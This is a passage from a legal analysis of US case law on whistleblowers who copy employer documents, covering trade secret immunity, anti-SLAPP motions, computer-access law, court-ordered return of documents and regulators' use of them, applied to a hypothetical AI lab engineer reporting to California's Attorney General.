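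An employee will often have some violation to suspect, such as a breach of her lab's own safety framework. Section 1833(b) requires only that she suspect a violation and doesn't expressly require good grounds. She would be wise to name in her email the rule she thinks the company has broken, because an email that mentions only a danger gives a court much less reason to apply the immunity. This works only if she actually suspects a violation.

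### FirstEnergy v. Pircio

The immunity covers "disclosure" of a secret, but an employee usually has to copy a document before disclosing it. *FirstEnergy Corp. et al. v. Pircio*, a 2021 decision of the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, has the fullest discussion of this gap.

Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the energy company FirstEnergy comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In 2020 prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a corruption scandal that involved a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files from a shared workspace and gave them to his lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. The two companies alleged that he did this after Clearsulting dismissed him, and that some files had nothing to do with his work. They sued him under trade secret, computer-access and contract law.

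Judge J. Philip Calabrese dismissed the trade secret claims, and rejected three arguments against the immunity:

1. The companies said that Pircio might not have acted "solely" to report wrongdoing. The judge called this speculation, since they didn't allege that anyone except his lawyer and the government had received the files. He added that impure motives would not change the result if the disclosure itself stayed within the limits.
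2. They said that the immunity covered the disclosure but not the improper acquisition. The judge replied that the statute's definition of "improper means" lists theft, bribery and similar conduct, but not going beyond the access one has been given. A whistleblower would otherwise be immune for handing over a file but liable for obtaining it, which made little sense to him.
3. They relied on a clause that preserves liability for acts such as "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". He read this clause as keeping other laws in force, particularly computer-access law, and not as an exception to the immunity.

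The second answer is the most useful to an AI lab employee but also the easiest to challenge. The definition of "improper means" has the word "includes" before its list of acts, and lawyers usually read that word as introducing examples, so another judge could add exceeding one's access to the list. The argument from the law's purpose is stronger, because Congress can hardly have expected whistleblowers to disclose documents they had never obtained.

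The judge also rejected the federal computer-access claim and limited the contract claim, partly because Pircio's employment agreement included the immunity. But he left Ohio's courts to decide the remaining state-law claims, including one based on an Ohio crime of using a computer network beyond one's authority. The ruling didn't end Pircio's risk of liability, and it doesn't bind courts in California.

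Most employees should also expect to wait longer than Pircio did. He won before any exchange of evidence because the companies had attached his lawyer's letter to their complaint, and the letter stated that only the lawyer and government officials had seen the documents. Courts in Unum v. Loftus and two later cases refused to dismiss claims at the same stage because they couldn't yet tell where the documents had gone or why. Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) reports an earlier win for an employee, in Christian v. Lannett. Judge Calabrese found little guidance in that case because the employee had disclosed the documents under a court order and had taken them before the 2016 act.

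### Can she get the lawsuit thrown out early?

A lawsuit can hurt an employee even if the company loses, because she must pay for a defence while she is probably out of work. In California, she can respond with an anti-SLAPP motion (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation"). She must first show that the claim arises from protected speech or petitioning, which includes statements to official bodies. The company must then show that it has a reasonable chance of winning. If it can't, the court strikes out the claim and the company normally pays her legal fees.

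In *West Hills Research and Development, Inc. v. Wyles* (California Court of Appeal, 2015), a company sued its former in-house lawyer, Terrence Wyles, for taking its trade secrets to set up a rival business, which he denied. Wyles had spent six months at West Hills, which developed bandages for burns. The company dismissed him after he accused its executives of embezzling more than $2 million. After the company sued, he gave the Colorado Supreme Court a memory stick of about 14,000 files. He said he had kept copies to preserve evidence for shareholders, on whose behalf he planned to sue.

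The appeal court let the company's case go ahead. The files included a business plan, draft patent applications and a technical description of the product, which went far beyond what Wyles needed to prove financial fraud. The judges also held that California's litigation privilege, which protects statements made in or before legal proceedings, covers communications, not the taking of documents. They did not decide whether he was liable. The opinion is unpublished, so lawyers can't normally cite it in California courts. The alleged plan to compete also makes his case much weaker than that of someone who only contacts a regulator.

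Published decisions have favored employees more. In *Fox Searchlight v. Paladino* (2001), an in-house lawyer kept confidential papers relevant to her dismissal and showed them to her lawyers. The appeal court held that her conduct qualified for anti-SLAPP protection. In *Greka Integrated, Inc. v. Lowrey* (2006), a safety manager said he had found many violations of worker safety and environmental rules. Greka sued him, accusing him of taking emails and other documents and showing them to outsiders, including competitors. The courts struck out the lawsuit. Of these employees, his position was probably the closest to an AI safety researcher's.

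A company can also lose when the whistleblower took a very large number of documents. In *MMM Holdings, Inc. v. Reich* (Justia), the plaintiffs sued a whistleblower's lawyer for refusing to return some 26,000 documents that his client had taken. According to Proskauer's *MMM Holdings, Inc. v. Reich* (2018), the appeal court upheld the decision to strike out the case. But the defendant was the lawyer who had received the files, so the result offers little guidance on whether the employee who took them would be liable.

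Federal judges in California have not always been so protective of employees. Seyfarth Shaw's *Second Shot at Anti-SLAPP Motion Fails in Trade Secrets Dispute* (2017) describes a former beer company employee who took documents for use in a class action. The court held that whistleblower protection didn't cover giving them to lawyers for that purpose, and that the litigation privilege didn't excuse taking them.

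An engineer who downloads company files and emails the Attorney General could use California's anti-SLAPP procedure to try to strike claims the company brings against her. Her best chance would be against a claim based on the email, since she was asking an official to investigate. A claim based on the download would be harder to strike. The procedure doesn't apply to federal claims, so the company could avoid it by suing under federal trade secret law.

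### Computer-access law after Van Buren

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by using a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. It also allows some civil lawsuits. Courts long disagreed about whether an employee broke this law if she used her own login for a purpose her employer had forbidden.

In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a Georgia police sergeant had not exceeded his authorized access by looking up a licence plate in a police database for money. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to her, such as particular files or folders, and not by opening a file she is allowed to open for a bad reason.

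For most AI lab employees, Van Buren removes the main federal risk. If an engineer's account lets her open the incident log, copying it for the Attorney General isn't a computer crime just because company policy forbids it. However, the Supreme Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can make a folder off limits, or whether a written rule can too. A lab might rely on a rule that bars her team from a specific folder. A general instruction to open files only for work looks too similar to the policy in Van Buren to make the files off limits.

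She would lose this protection if she borrowed a colleague's password. In United States v. Nosal (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a former employee whose associates used a current employee's login after the company had revoked their own access. Downloading files after dismissal is risky for the same reason. Clearsulting alleged that Pircio had downloaded files after it dismissed him. He escaped liability, but the company had conceded that he was not a hacker.

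Deleting files is also dangerous. According to the *Erhart Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of California, 2016), Erhart admitted that after giving documents to the regulator, he deleted emails and documents from his laptop to make it harder for the bank to follow his audit trail. The bank based its federal computer claim on a provision about damage to computers and data, which *Van Buren* did not narrow. An employee who leaves the company's own copies alone avoids that claim and looks less like she is hiding something.

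California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, is broader than the federal act. It covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and takes or copies data without permission. The Ninth Circuit held in United States v. Christensen (2015) that a person can violate it even with a valid login. The section exempts acts within the scope of employment, which are those reasonably necessary for the employee's assigned work. Copying a log for a regulator will rarely qualify. The federal trade secret immunity doesn't apply, because section 502 isn't a trade secret law. The public-policy defence from Erhart may defeat a civil claim under the section, but it would not necessarily prevent a prosecution.

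### Theft and State v. Saavedra

Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 1832) punishes theft of trade secrets with up to 10 years in prison, but it requires more than unauthorized copying. Prosecutors must show that the person intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. In March 2024, they charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with companies in China. An employee who sends a test log to a regulator does not give anyone a comparable commercial benefit.

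California's own offence, in section 499c of the Penal Code, doesn't require an economic benefit. It can cover someone who copies a secret in breach of trust, intending to appropriate it for her own use or another person's. The federal immunity matters more here, because it also applies to prosecutions under state trade secret law. On Judge Calabrese's reading, it should protect the copying that came before a disclosure as well.

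The main warning about ordinary theft law comes from a New Jersey case. Ivonne Saavedra, a clerk for the North Bergen Board of Education, sued the board for discrimination and retaliation. Her lawyer later handed over 367 confidential student records she had taken, 69 of them the board's only file copies, according to the state. The board's lawyer told the county prosecutor, and a grand jury charged her with theft and official misconduct. She asked the courts to dismiss the charges, arguing that Quinlan had given employees a right to take documents for discrimination cases.

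In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (Patterson, 2015), a six-to-one majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected that argument. *Quinlan* concerned when an employer may punish an employee and had no bearing on criminal law. The majority also noted that Saavedra could have asked the judge in her own lawsuit to order the board to produce or preserve the records.

The decision left two defences open for trial. One is a claim of right, which in New Jersey protects a person who honestly believed she was entitled to take the property as she did, even if she was wrong. The other is a general defence of justification, which might also apply to the misconduct charge. A jury could weigh much the same factors as in Quinlan, but only after prosecutors had brought charges.

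Justice Albin, who had also dissented in Quinlan, thought this far too uncertain. He objected that whistleblowers would be "playing Russian roulette with their careers or their liberty", and that an employee might win millions in a discrimination case and go to prison for taking the documents that helped her win. He is right that a list of factors gives poor guidance to an employee deciding whether to copy a file.

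Still, Saavedra was in a weaker legal position than a typical AI lab employee would be. The misconduct charge applied only because she worked for the government. The theft charge required a purpose to deprive the board of its property, and her removal of original records was evidence of that purpose, whereas a company still has the original log after an engineer emails a copy.

### The log, the folder and the memo

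The engineer in the running example would face little legal risk for copying the twelve-page incident log. She used it in her work, so opening it didn't break federal computer-access law, and she can explain why she needed it to support her report. If she suspects a violation of SB 53, she has the trade secret immunity and a good public-policy defence to a contract claim. Her main remaining risk is section 502. If the log shows only a lawful danger, she no longer has clear immunity, and her contract defence depends heavily on whether she is a covered employee.

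The immunity may not matter for the lawyers' memo, since legal advice is often not a trade secret. The company would instead sue her for breaching her confidentiality agreement. She could defend herself by showing that she needed the memo to prove her allegations, but that will be hard if the log already proves them. The Ninth Circuit thought Cafasso's copying went too far partly because the files she copied included privileged documents.

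The folder of 4,000 files is her greatest legal risk. She can't explain why she needed each file, so on the contract claim her case is much closer to Cafasso's than to Erhart's. The trade secret immunity has no limit on quantity, and Pircio kept his immunity even though some of his files allegedly had nothing to do with his work. But the lab would argue that nobody sends thousands of model designs "solely" to report one incident. If her account didn't have access to a subfolder and she got in anyway, she may also have committed a federal crime.

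She would have done better to show her files to a lawyer first. The immunity covers disclosure to a lawyer for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation, and the lawyer could have sent only the few files that supported the report. The company could still sue her for copying the rest, but the Attorney General would not have received the model designs.

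## When do courts order documents returned or exclude them from a lawsuit?

Judges often order an employee to return documents she copied, but they are more reluctant to stop her from using the relevant ones as evidence in her own lawsuit. She may have to give a document back and still be able to use it at trial, once the company has produced it in discovery. The main exception is privileged documents, which she can usually neither keep nor use as evidence.

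### Where the court's power comes from

A company that wants its documents back usually asks for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The request must rest on a legal claim. If the employee signed an agreement to return company documents when she left, the company can sue for breach of contract. It can also sue under trade secret law, or for conversion of its property.

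Most companies want the documents back long before trial, so they ask for a preliminary injunction. The judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, which side would suffer more from the decision, and what the public interest requires.

Once a lawsuit is under way, the court can also use its inherent power to protect its proceedings from abuse, even if the company has no claim of its own. A law-book chapter, *4.4 Court’s Inherent Powers Sanctions*, lists fees, exclusion of evidence and dismissal among the penalties, and says judges should use dismissal with the greatest caution. A court can also penalise an employee for something she did before the lawsuit began if she tries to benefit from it in the suit. Carlton Fields' *When Terminated Employees Steal*, a law firm's article for companies, quotes a 1997 New York decision,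 Fayemi v. Hambrecht & Quist, in which the court reasoned that a court "becomes complicit in the misconduct" if it lets a party use improperly obtained evidence.

An employee who sues for retaliation therefore takes on a new risk, because the judge hearing her case can punish her for how she got her evidence.

### An employee who kept his copies

Benjamin Rine and a colleague sued Home Bound Healthcare under the False Claims Act, alleging that it had submitted false claims to Medicare. Rine had company files on his home computer because his job required them. When the company learned of the lawsuit in November 2014, it put him on leave and asked for its property back. He put encrypted copies of the files on two hard drives, gave one to the company and sent the other to his lawyer, who kept it in a sealed envelope. The company later dismissed him, partly for misappropriating its property,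 and asked the court to order him to return everything he still had.

In *Shmushkovich et al v. Home Bound Healthcare, Inc. et al* (Durkin, 2015), a federal judge in Illinois refused to order Rine to return the whole drive. Rine could keep copies of any documents relevant to his claims, but he had to destroy the rest and give the company a list of what he kept so it could dispute their relevance. The judge thought that making Rine return documents he would inevitably get back during the lawsuit would only add cost and delay. The company knew what he had because it held an identical copy.

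The company settled the case for $6.5 million in 2016, according to Law360's *Shmushkovich et al v. Home Bound Healthcare, Inc. et al*.

The judge relied heavily on the purpose of the False Claims Act. The act requires a person who sues to give the government "all material evidence" for the claim, and an insider can usually get that only from the employer's files, according to *Copying Documents to Support Your Claims* by Constantine Cannon, a firm that represents whistleblowers. The firm's claim that courts have "universally protected" such people from lawsuits over the documents is too strong, since Judge Durkin himself listed several decisions that let companies sue employees who may have taken too much.

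An AI lab employee can use the False Claims Act only if the lab has cheated the government, for example by lying about a model's test results to win a federal contract. SB 53 doesn't require her to submit evidence with her report. She can still argue that a report about a dangerous model serves the public as much as a report about Medicare bills, but a judge would have less statutory support for letting her keep the files.

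### A return order despite the trade secret immunity

Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurance company Unum, fared much worse. In September 2016, Unum's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation of its claims practices. Security cameras then filmed him leaving the office with two boxes and a briefcase on a Sunday, and with a shopping bag full of documents that Tuesday evening. On Thursday he left with another full bag and his company laptop. According to Orrick, his lawyer told Unum that the documents might be evidence in government inquiries and that Loftus had taken them to keep them from being destroyed. He returned the laptop in October but kept the papers.

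Unum sued, and Loftus claimed federal trade secret immunity because he had given the documents to his lawyer. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (Hillman, 2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts let the trade secret claims go ahead and granted the injunction based only on the conversion claim. The immunity covers only trade secret law, so it gave Loftus no direct defence to that claim.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) argues that the decision misread the immunity and will discourage the people Congress wanted to protect. The criticism seems right about one part of the judge's reasoning. He counted the lack of a whistleblower lawsuit against Loftus, but the immunity covers *investigating* a suspected violation, which normally comes before any lawsuit. Even under a better reading, Loftus might still have had to return the documents.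 If the trade secret claims had failed, the judge could have kept the conversion claim, or Unum could have taken it to a state court.

California law may make this route harder for an AI lab. In Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel (2010), a state appeal court held that California's trade secret statute displaces most other non-contractual claims, including conversion, that rest on the same facts as a trade secret claim. A lab that sues for conversion to avoid the immunity could therefore be limited to a trade secret claim, where the immunity applies. The statute preserves contract claims, though, so a lab could still rely on a signed promise to return documents.

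Judge Hillman gave Loftus one day to deliver the documents to the court rather than to Unum. Both sides then had to index them before Unum could ask for them back. This gave Loftus some protection, because Unum couldn't lose a document unnoticed once it was in the index.

Two other terms of the order would worry someone who reports to a regulator. Loftus could not give the documents to any third party without the court's permission, with no exception for government agencies. He and his lawyer also had to state under oath whether anyone else had received copies, and in what circumstances. An employee who had reported anonymously would have to reveal her report under a term like that, unless she persuaded the judge to let her answer in private.

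### Return without exclusion

*Ashman v. Solectron* shows how an employee can lose a dispute over possession of documents but keep his evidence. William Ashman, who administered servers for Solectron in Milpitas, California, was diagnosed with cancer and took two periods of leave. He said that after he returned, he found an organisation chart and presentation slides showing that the company planned to lay him off because of his absences. He downloaded them and showed them to his supervisor. By his account, the company then deleted the documents from its system and laid him off in March 2005.

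Ashman's later conduct was much harder to defend. Solectron said that after it dismissed him, it caught him in its network reading senior managers' emails. Police arrested him, and he pleaded no contest to a misdemeanour under section 502, California's computer crime law. In his discrimination lawsuit, he produced company documents he had apparently obtained before and after his dismissal.

Solectron asked the court to dismiss the case, remove Ashman's lawyers, or at least order the documents returned and ban their use. In December 2008 Judge Fogel ordered Ashman to return everything within seven days and destroy any remaining copies. The judge also banned any use of privileged content and made Ashman pay the company's expenses for the motion. But Ashman could use any document Solectron later produced in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents the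 other requests.

The judge reasoned that Solectron would probably have had to produce most of the documents anyway, and that excluding them would give the company a "windfall strategic advantage" because several were central to Ashman's claims. K&L Gates' *Ashman v. Solectron Corp* adds that the judge preferred to decide the case on its merits and that the misconduct had stopped. Judge Durkin later said the decision imposed no sanctions, which isn't quite right, since Ashman had to pay those expenses.

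A New York court had reached a similar result ten years earlier in Herrera v. Clipper Group. According to Carlton Fields, the employee copied thousands of pages, some of them clearly confidential, and could still use the information that wasn't privileged. The firm concludes that "to some degree, theft pays" for an employee who takes only unprivileged documents. That is a fair complaint from a company's point of view, but a court that excluded those documents would decide the case without evidence the employee was entitled to see, and companies that had broken the law would benefit most.

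### Exclusion even though discovery would have produced the document

Judge Bredar, a federal judge in Maryland, gave more weight to deterrence in Campbell v. Aberdeen Proving Ground Federal Credit Union (2025). Berman quotes the decision at length in *“Self Help” Discovery Results in Striking of Wrongfully Obtained Evidence*. Campbell sued the credit union for employment discrimination after it hired someone else for a managerial job. Her complaint included a table with that person's name and salary, which she had found in the credit union's computer systems.

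She said she administered the human resources system and had access to every personnel file. The credit union replied that it had expressly barred her from opening the records. The judge didn't need to decide who was right, because an ethics rule forbade employees to use confidential information for anything except normal business, and her lawsuit wasn't normal business. He struck the material from her complaint and barred her from using it as evidence, "even if it would otherwise be discoverable", except to rebut the credit union's evidence or challenge a witness's credibility. For example, she could presumably produce the table if a manager testified that the successful candidate earned no more than she did.

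Campbell also argued that the credit union would have altered the records if it had known about her claim. The judge found this unconvincing and said she should have taken her fears to the court in any case. The information was accurate, but that didn't help her either. The judge didn't fine her or make her pay the credit union's fees.

Ashman pleaded no contest to a computer crime and could still use the documents that Solectron produced, while Campbell, who may have had permission to open her files, couldn't use them to prove her case at all. The outcomes differed partly because Campbell put a colleague's salary in a court filing, which harmed someone uninvolved in the dispute. The main reason is probably that judges have wide discretion in these cases and disagree about whether fairness to the plaintiff matters more than deterrence.

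*Campbell* is a worrying decision for AI lab employees because the credit union's rule covered all information that employees obtained at work. Many technology companies have similar rules, and under this reasoning, copying almost any record could break one. The judge's advice to go to the court first doesn't help an engineer who has no lawsuit and only wants to warn a regulator. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a private discrimination claim, not a report that a statute invites.

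### Fees, disqualified lawyers and dismissal

Ben Ferris was the chief compliance officer of the government contractor Alutiiq and believed its subsidiaries were misrepresenting themselves as small businesses to win federal contracts. He downloaded documents to an external hard drive and sued under the False Claims Act in 2013. Nine of the documents were privileged. Proskauer reports that he disclosed them only after discovery began in 2015, and that the company then asked the court to dismiss his case.

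The judge, in Alaska, found that Ferris had deliberately broken the norms of litigation but refused to dismiss the case, because the documents had played only a minimal part in it, the company's defence had not suffered, and he strongly preferred to decide cases on their merits. Instead, he ordered Ferris to pay the company's costs of dealing with the nine documents. The company asked for almost $400,000, which the judge called excessive, and in October 2017 he awarded it $169,994. Law360's *Ferris v. Afognak Native Corporation et al*, which lists the case under another company's name, reports that in August he had also rejected a separate attempt to dismiss the lawsuit.

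Judges sometimes make the employee's lawyers pay as well. In Glynn v. EDO (2010), a federal court in Maryland imposed a $20,000 sanction on an employee and his law firm, partly because they had improperly received internal documents from someone at the company.

An employee can also lose her lawyers. Oscar Sanchez was in charge of quality and regulatory compliance at Maquet, a medical device maker. After a disciplinary warning in 2015, he told a senior colleague that he had kept "burn files", including copies of two executives' hard drives, to use against the company if it tried to get rid of him. Maquet dismissed him two months after the warning, and he sued under New Jersey's whistleblower statute. His lawyers had some of Maquet's privileged emails for nine months before they told the company.

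The trial judge removed the lawyers from the case and gave Sanchez ten days to return all of Maquet's property. A state appeal court upheld both orders in *Oscar Sanchez v. Maquet Getinge Group* (Fuentes, 2018). It applied the seven *Quinlan* factors to decide whether he had to return the documents. Sharing the documents with lawyers to find out whether he had a case counted in his favour. But he had broken clear company policies, the documents were highly confidential, and he had no evidence that Maquet would have lost or destroyed them.

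According to Genova Burns' *“Burn Files” and Employee Self-Help* (2018), the appeal court called disqualification a harsh remedy that judges should use sparingly. It still upheld the disqualification because the lawyers' delay had made the harm impossible to undo. The opinion is unpublished and sets no precedent. In a published decision, Clark v. Superior Court (2011), a California appeal court similarly upheld the disqualification of lawyers who had read privileged documents that their client, a former VeriSign executive, took when he left.

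If a judge removes an employee's law firm from a case, the new lawyer has to learn the case from the beginning. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings may not want to take on such a client.

The worst outcome for a plaintiff is dismissal of the whole case. In Lipin v. Bender (1994), New York's highest court upheld the dismissal of a case in which the plaintiff took the other side's privileged documents off a table at a discovery hearing, copied them and gave them to her lawyer. K&L Gates' *Weaver v. Zenimax Media, Inc* describes a 2004 case in which a Maryland trial court dismissed a former employee's wrongful discharge claim because he had got into executives' offices, computers and email accounts, which the judge called "civil vigilantism". An employee who copies a file she uses at work is in a different position from either plaintiff.

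### Why judges are strictest about privileged documents

If an employee copies an ordinary document that the company would have had to produce anyway, such as an incident log, she sees it early but gains little that she wasn't entitled to. She was never entitled to the company's privileged legal advice, and returning it doesn't undo the advantage, because her lawyers have already read it. As the court in Fayemi put it, they cannot "unlearn" what it said, so judges sometimes require her to replace them.

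The judge in Ferris's case held that even if public policy lets whistleblowers take some confidential documents, it doesn't let them take privileged ones. The company also keeps its privilege when an employee takes a document without permission. Judge Durkin warned that Rine's possession of privileged files would not by itself end the company's protection, and that he might hold a hearing if Rine's lawyer read any.

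An employee can't always tell which documents are privileged. In the Maquet case, Sanchez and a colleague copied a company lawyer into some emails about whether the company was complying with federal rules. The lawyer never replied, but the court held that the emails were privileged because the senders had included him so that he could give advice if necessary. Sanchez himself had labelled some of them as privileged. A safety researcher who copies a lawyer into an email about a failed test could make it harder for anyone to use that email later. The privilege protects the communication and not the underlying facts, so she could still testify about what happened in the test.

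*Wadler v. Bio-Rad* is an important exception. Sanford Wadler, Bio-Rad's general counsel (its chief lawyer) for nearly 25 years, warned the board's audit committee about possible bribery in China. Four months later, in June 2013, the company dismissed him, citing poor performance and behaviour. Shortly before the trial, Bio-Rad asked the court to exclude nearly all his evidence, including any testimony based on what he had learned as general counsel.

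In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories, Inc. et al* (Spero, 2016), the judge refused to exclude privileged information, for two reasons. Federal law governed the privilege because Wadler was suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act also overrides California's stricter ethics rules for lawyers, the judge held, as National Law Review's *California Federal Court Permits Whistleblowing Lawyer to Use Privileged Information* reports. Zuckerman Spaeder, a law firm, explains that Wadler could therefore use privileged information that was "reasonably necessary" to a claim or defence.

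Bio-Rad had also given up much of the privilege by disclosing the information itself. It showed the SEC a 41-page presentation about its lawyers' investigation of Wadler's allegations. It then sent the Labor Department five statements from senior people that described dealings with lawyers, and filed some of the same material in public court records. A company can't use its lawyers' conclusions to defend itself and withhold the rest of what they said on the same subject.

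Wadler later won a jury verdict, part of which the Ninth Circuit set aside on grounds unrelated to privilege.

The federal rule in *Wadler* would probably not help an engineer who sues under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code or under SB 53. Even federal courts apply state privilege law to state claims, and California's is stricter. Zuckerman Spaeder notes that the state allows a lawyer's whistleblower claim only if the lawyer can prove it without breaching the privilege. An engineer isn't bound by a lawyer's ethics rules, but copying the company's privileged documents doesn't end the privilege. A waiver argument is more promising, because a lab that defends itself by saying its lawyers approved a model's release may have to disclose their advice.

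### Does it matter if she can ask for the documents again?

Judge Hillman thought that a return order would cause Loftus "minimal hardship" because he could request the documents in discovery if he sued Unum. But the judge admitted in a footnote that a later court might not let Loftus have them. The same argument supported the order in Ashman's case, while Judge Durkin used it against return, which he considered a waste of time. The argument holds only if the employee's claim reaches discovery, the company preserves the files, and she can describe them well enough to request them.

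The argument does not help an employee who has no lawsuit. An employee who does sue may first have to survive a motion to dismiss. In federal court, her complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, which is harder without the documents. If her contract requires private arbitration, she may get much less discovery than a court would allow.

A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, so it takes a serious risk if it deletes a document that a judge has just made an employee return. The greater danger is that the company's own copy disappeared earlier. After Ashman returned his copies, Solectron said it had to produce only the documents it could find in its own files, which left out those he accused it of deleting. Its lawyer had the returned copies, but Solectron argued that this didn't count.

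Another judge rejected all of these arguments in *Ashman v. Solectron Corporation et al* (Lloyd, 2009). Solectron had demanded the documents back on the grounds that it owned them, so it could not plausibly deny that it controlled them. It also argued that some might not be authentic, but the judge said that was an issue for trial and not a reason to withhold them. He ordered Solectron to produce the relevant, non-privileged documents within ten days and to pay $2,500 towards Ashman's legal fees.

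Ashman got his evidence back, but more than six months after the return order. His third set of requests alone included over 200 disputed ones, and he had to go back to court to enforce them. He also succeeded only because he had copied the documents. If he had just made a note of them and waited, nothing would have been left to request, assuming his account of the deletion is true. The discovery argument can justify ordering an employee to return copies during a lawsuit, but it's a poor reason to say the employee never needed to make them.

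She must also be able to identify the documents she wants. An AI lab may keep thousands of test logs under internal code names, and a judge could reject a request for "all records about dangerous models" as too broad. An employee who has held the document can ask for it by title and date, unless she had to surrender her notes too. Sanchez's contract, for example, required him to hand over company information without keeping any "copies, notes, or excerpts". An index like the one in Unum solves most of this problem and puts little burden on the company.

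Even if discovery succeeds completely, it may not help the regulator. Courts often issue protective orders that limit the use of documents produced in a lawsuit to that case. An employee who gets her log back under such an order may be able to show it to a jury but not send it to the Attorney General. The discovery argument covers only her interest in compensation, but she may have copied the log to warn someone about a danger.

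### What the engineer would have to give back

Suppose the lab in the running example dismisses the engineer, she sues in California under section 1102.5, and the lab asks for the return of her own copies of the log, the folder and the memo. (The Attorney General's copies raise different issues.)

She would probably have to return the log. In *Pillsbury, Madison & Sutro v. Schectman* (1997), a California appeals court upheld an order to return documents that employees had taken from a law firm to support their discrimination claims. She could ask the judge to follow *Shmushkovich* instead, since the lab knows which twelve pages she has. But that decision depended on a federal statute that doesn't apply to her.

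An order to return the log shouldn't hurt the employee much if she acts quickly. The log is clearly relevant, because it shows why she believed the lab was breaking the law, and she can identify it by title and date. Before she hands it over, her lawyer should ask for an index, an order that the lab preserve the original file and the data showing who edited it and when, and permission to keep communicating with the Attorney General. That permission would avoid the problem with the terms in *Unum*. If the log contains trade secrets, the judge can keep it out of the public file without excluding it. A judge who follows *Campbell* might exclude it, but the employee has a better answer than Campbell had, because section 1102.5 protects reports to the government.

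She has little chance of keeping the folder. At best, she could get an order like Rine's, which would let her keep the relevant files if she destroyed the others and listed what remained. Sorting 4,000 files at two minutes each would take about 133 hours, and her lawyer might charge for all of it. If she refused to return the model designs, or had broken into a restricted area to get them, she would risk paying the lab's fees as well.

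The memo could do the most damage to her lawsuit. Under California law she almost certainly can't use it, unless the lab has waived the privilege or sought the advice to commit a crime or fraud. To avoid the penalties that Ferris and Sanchez faced, her lawyer should stop reading the memo as soon as it looks privileged, seal it and tell the lab at once.

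## Can a regulator keep and use records that an employee took?

A regulator can usually keep and use the records, as long as it had no part in taking them. A court order requiring an employee to return records normally binds only her and people acting with her. If the regulator already has its own copy, the company needs a separate legal ground for a claim against the government.

A lab's main argument against a regulator's use of the records would rest on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. But the amendment restrains federal and state officials, not private people. An employee who copies files on her own initiative may break her contract or even commit a crime, but she does not carry out a search under the amendment. An official who later accepts the files generally hasn't carried out a search either.

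Trade secret law places few additional limits on a regulator keeping and using records that an employee took. The federal section that gives whistleblowers immunity also exempts "any otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local government body.

### Burdeau v. McDowell

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), in which a company took papers from one of its officers. J. C. McDowell ran the natural gas business of a group of oil and gas companies managed by Henry L. Doherty & Co., which dismissed him for alleged fraud. In March 1920, a company representative took over his Pittsburgh office. While detectives were in charge of the rooms, someone blew open two safes and forced open his desk. The company shipped his private papers to New York and in June gave the Justice Department a letter from the desk. The company also had parts of a diary in which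 he had noted his commissions.

McDowell asked a federal court to return the papers before prosecutors could show them to a grand jury. The trial judge agreed, although he found no sign that any official had been involved in the search. He reasoned that officials could not use stolen property once its owner had asked for it back. He also barred prosecutors from using anything they had learned from the papers.

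The Supreme Court reversed the judge's order. Justice Day wrote that no federal official knew of the taking until months afterwards, so the government had not violated the Fourth Amendment. The Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves, didn't help McDowell because nobody had compelled him to do anything. Justice Day added that prosecutors could have subpoenaed the papers if they had learned that someone else held them. McDowell remained free to sue the people who took the papers.

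Justice Brandeis, joined by Justice Holmes, dissented. He pointed out that a court would make the thief return the papers, and he thought officials should follow the same rules as citizens. In his view, using papers they knew to be stolen would "shock the common man's sense of decency and fair play".

Brandeis was right that the result is odd. An engineer may have to surrender a log that the Attorney General can keep, even though the state has it only because she took it. The majority's point about subpoenas is a little circular, since an agency often learns that a document exists only when someone takes it. But the trial judge's rule would have let a company recover the evidence against it just by asking promptly. The dissent is also more persuasive when applied to a personal diary than to a company's incident log.

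Courts still follow *Burdeau*. In *United States v. Mays* (2019), a federal court in Minnesota applied it to an agent who had knowingly kept a stolen laptop. Syfert's *Burdeau v. McDowell*, an automated citation index, lists 2025 appeals decisions from Texas and Ohio that cite the case.

### Knoll Associates v. FTC

The rule is different if the private person acts as the government's agent. In *Gouled v. United States*, decided a few months before *Burdeau*, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for a man whose papers a government "office spy" had taken, according to an Oxford University Press summary of the case.

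Herbert Prosser worked in a Michigan showroom that sold furniture for Knoll Associates, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had accused of charging competing customers different prices. On 9 December 1963, a witness heard him telephone the FTC, complain of "a raw deal" and offer to testify. He said he had enough papers to hang the company. On 5 January he sent documents from the showroom by air express to Bernard Turiel, an FTC lawyer on the case. Prosser admitted that he and Turiel had spoken "on any number of occasions".

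Knoll asked the FTC's hearing examiner to exclude the documents. Turiel told the examiner that nobody at the FTC had requested or invited them, but the examiner disregarded the denial because Turiel and another lawyer refused to testify. He still admitted the documents. According to *Knoll Associates, Inc. v. Dixon* (S.D.N.Y. 1964), a decision in a separate lawsuit over the case, he had ruled that the FTC had "absolutely nothing to do" with how Prosser got them. Both lawyers testified under oath at later hearings (FTC, 1966).

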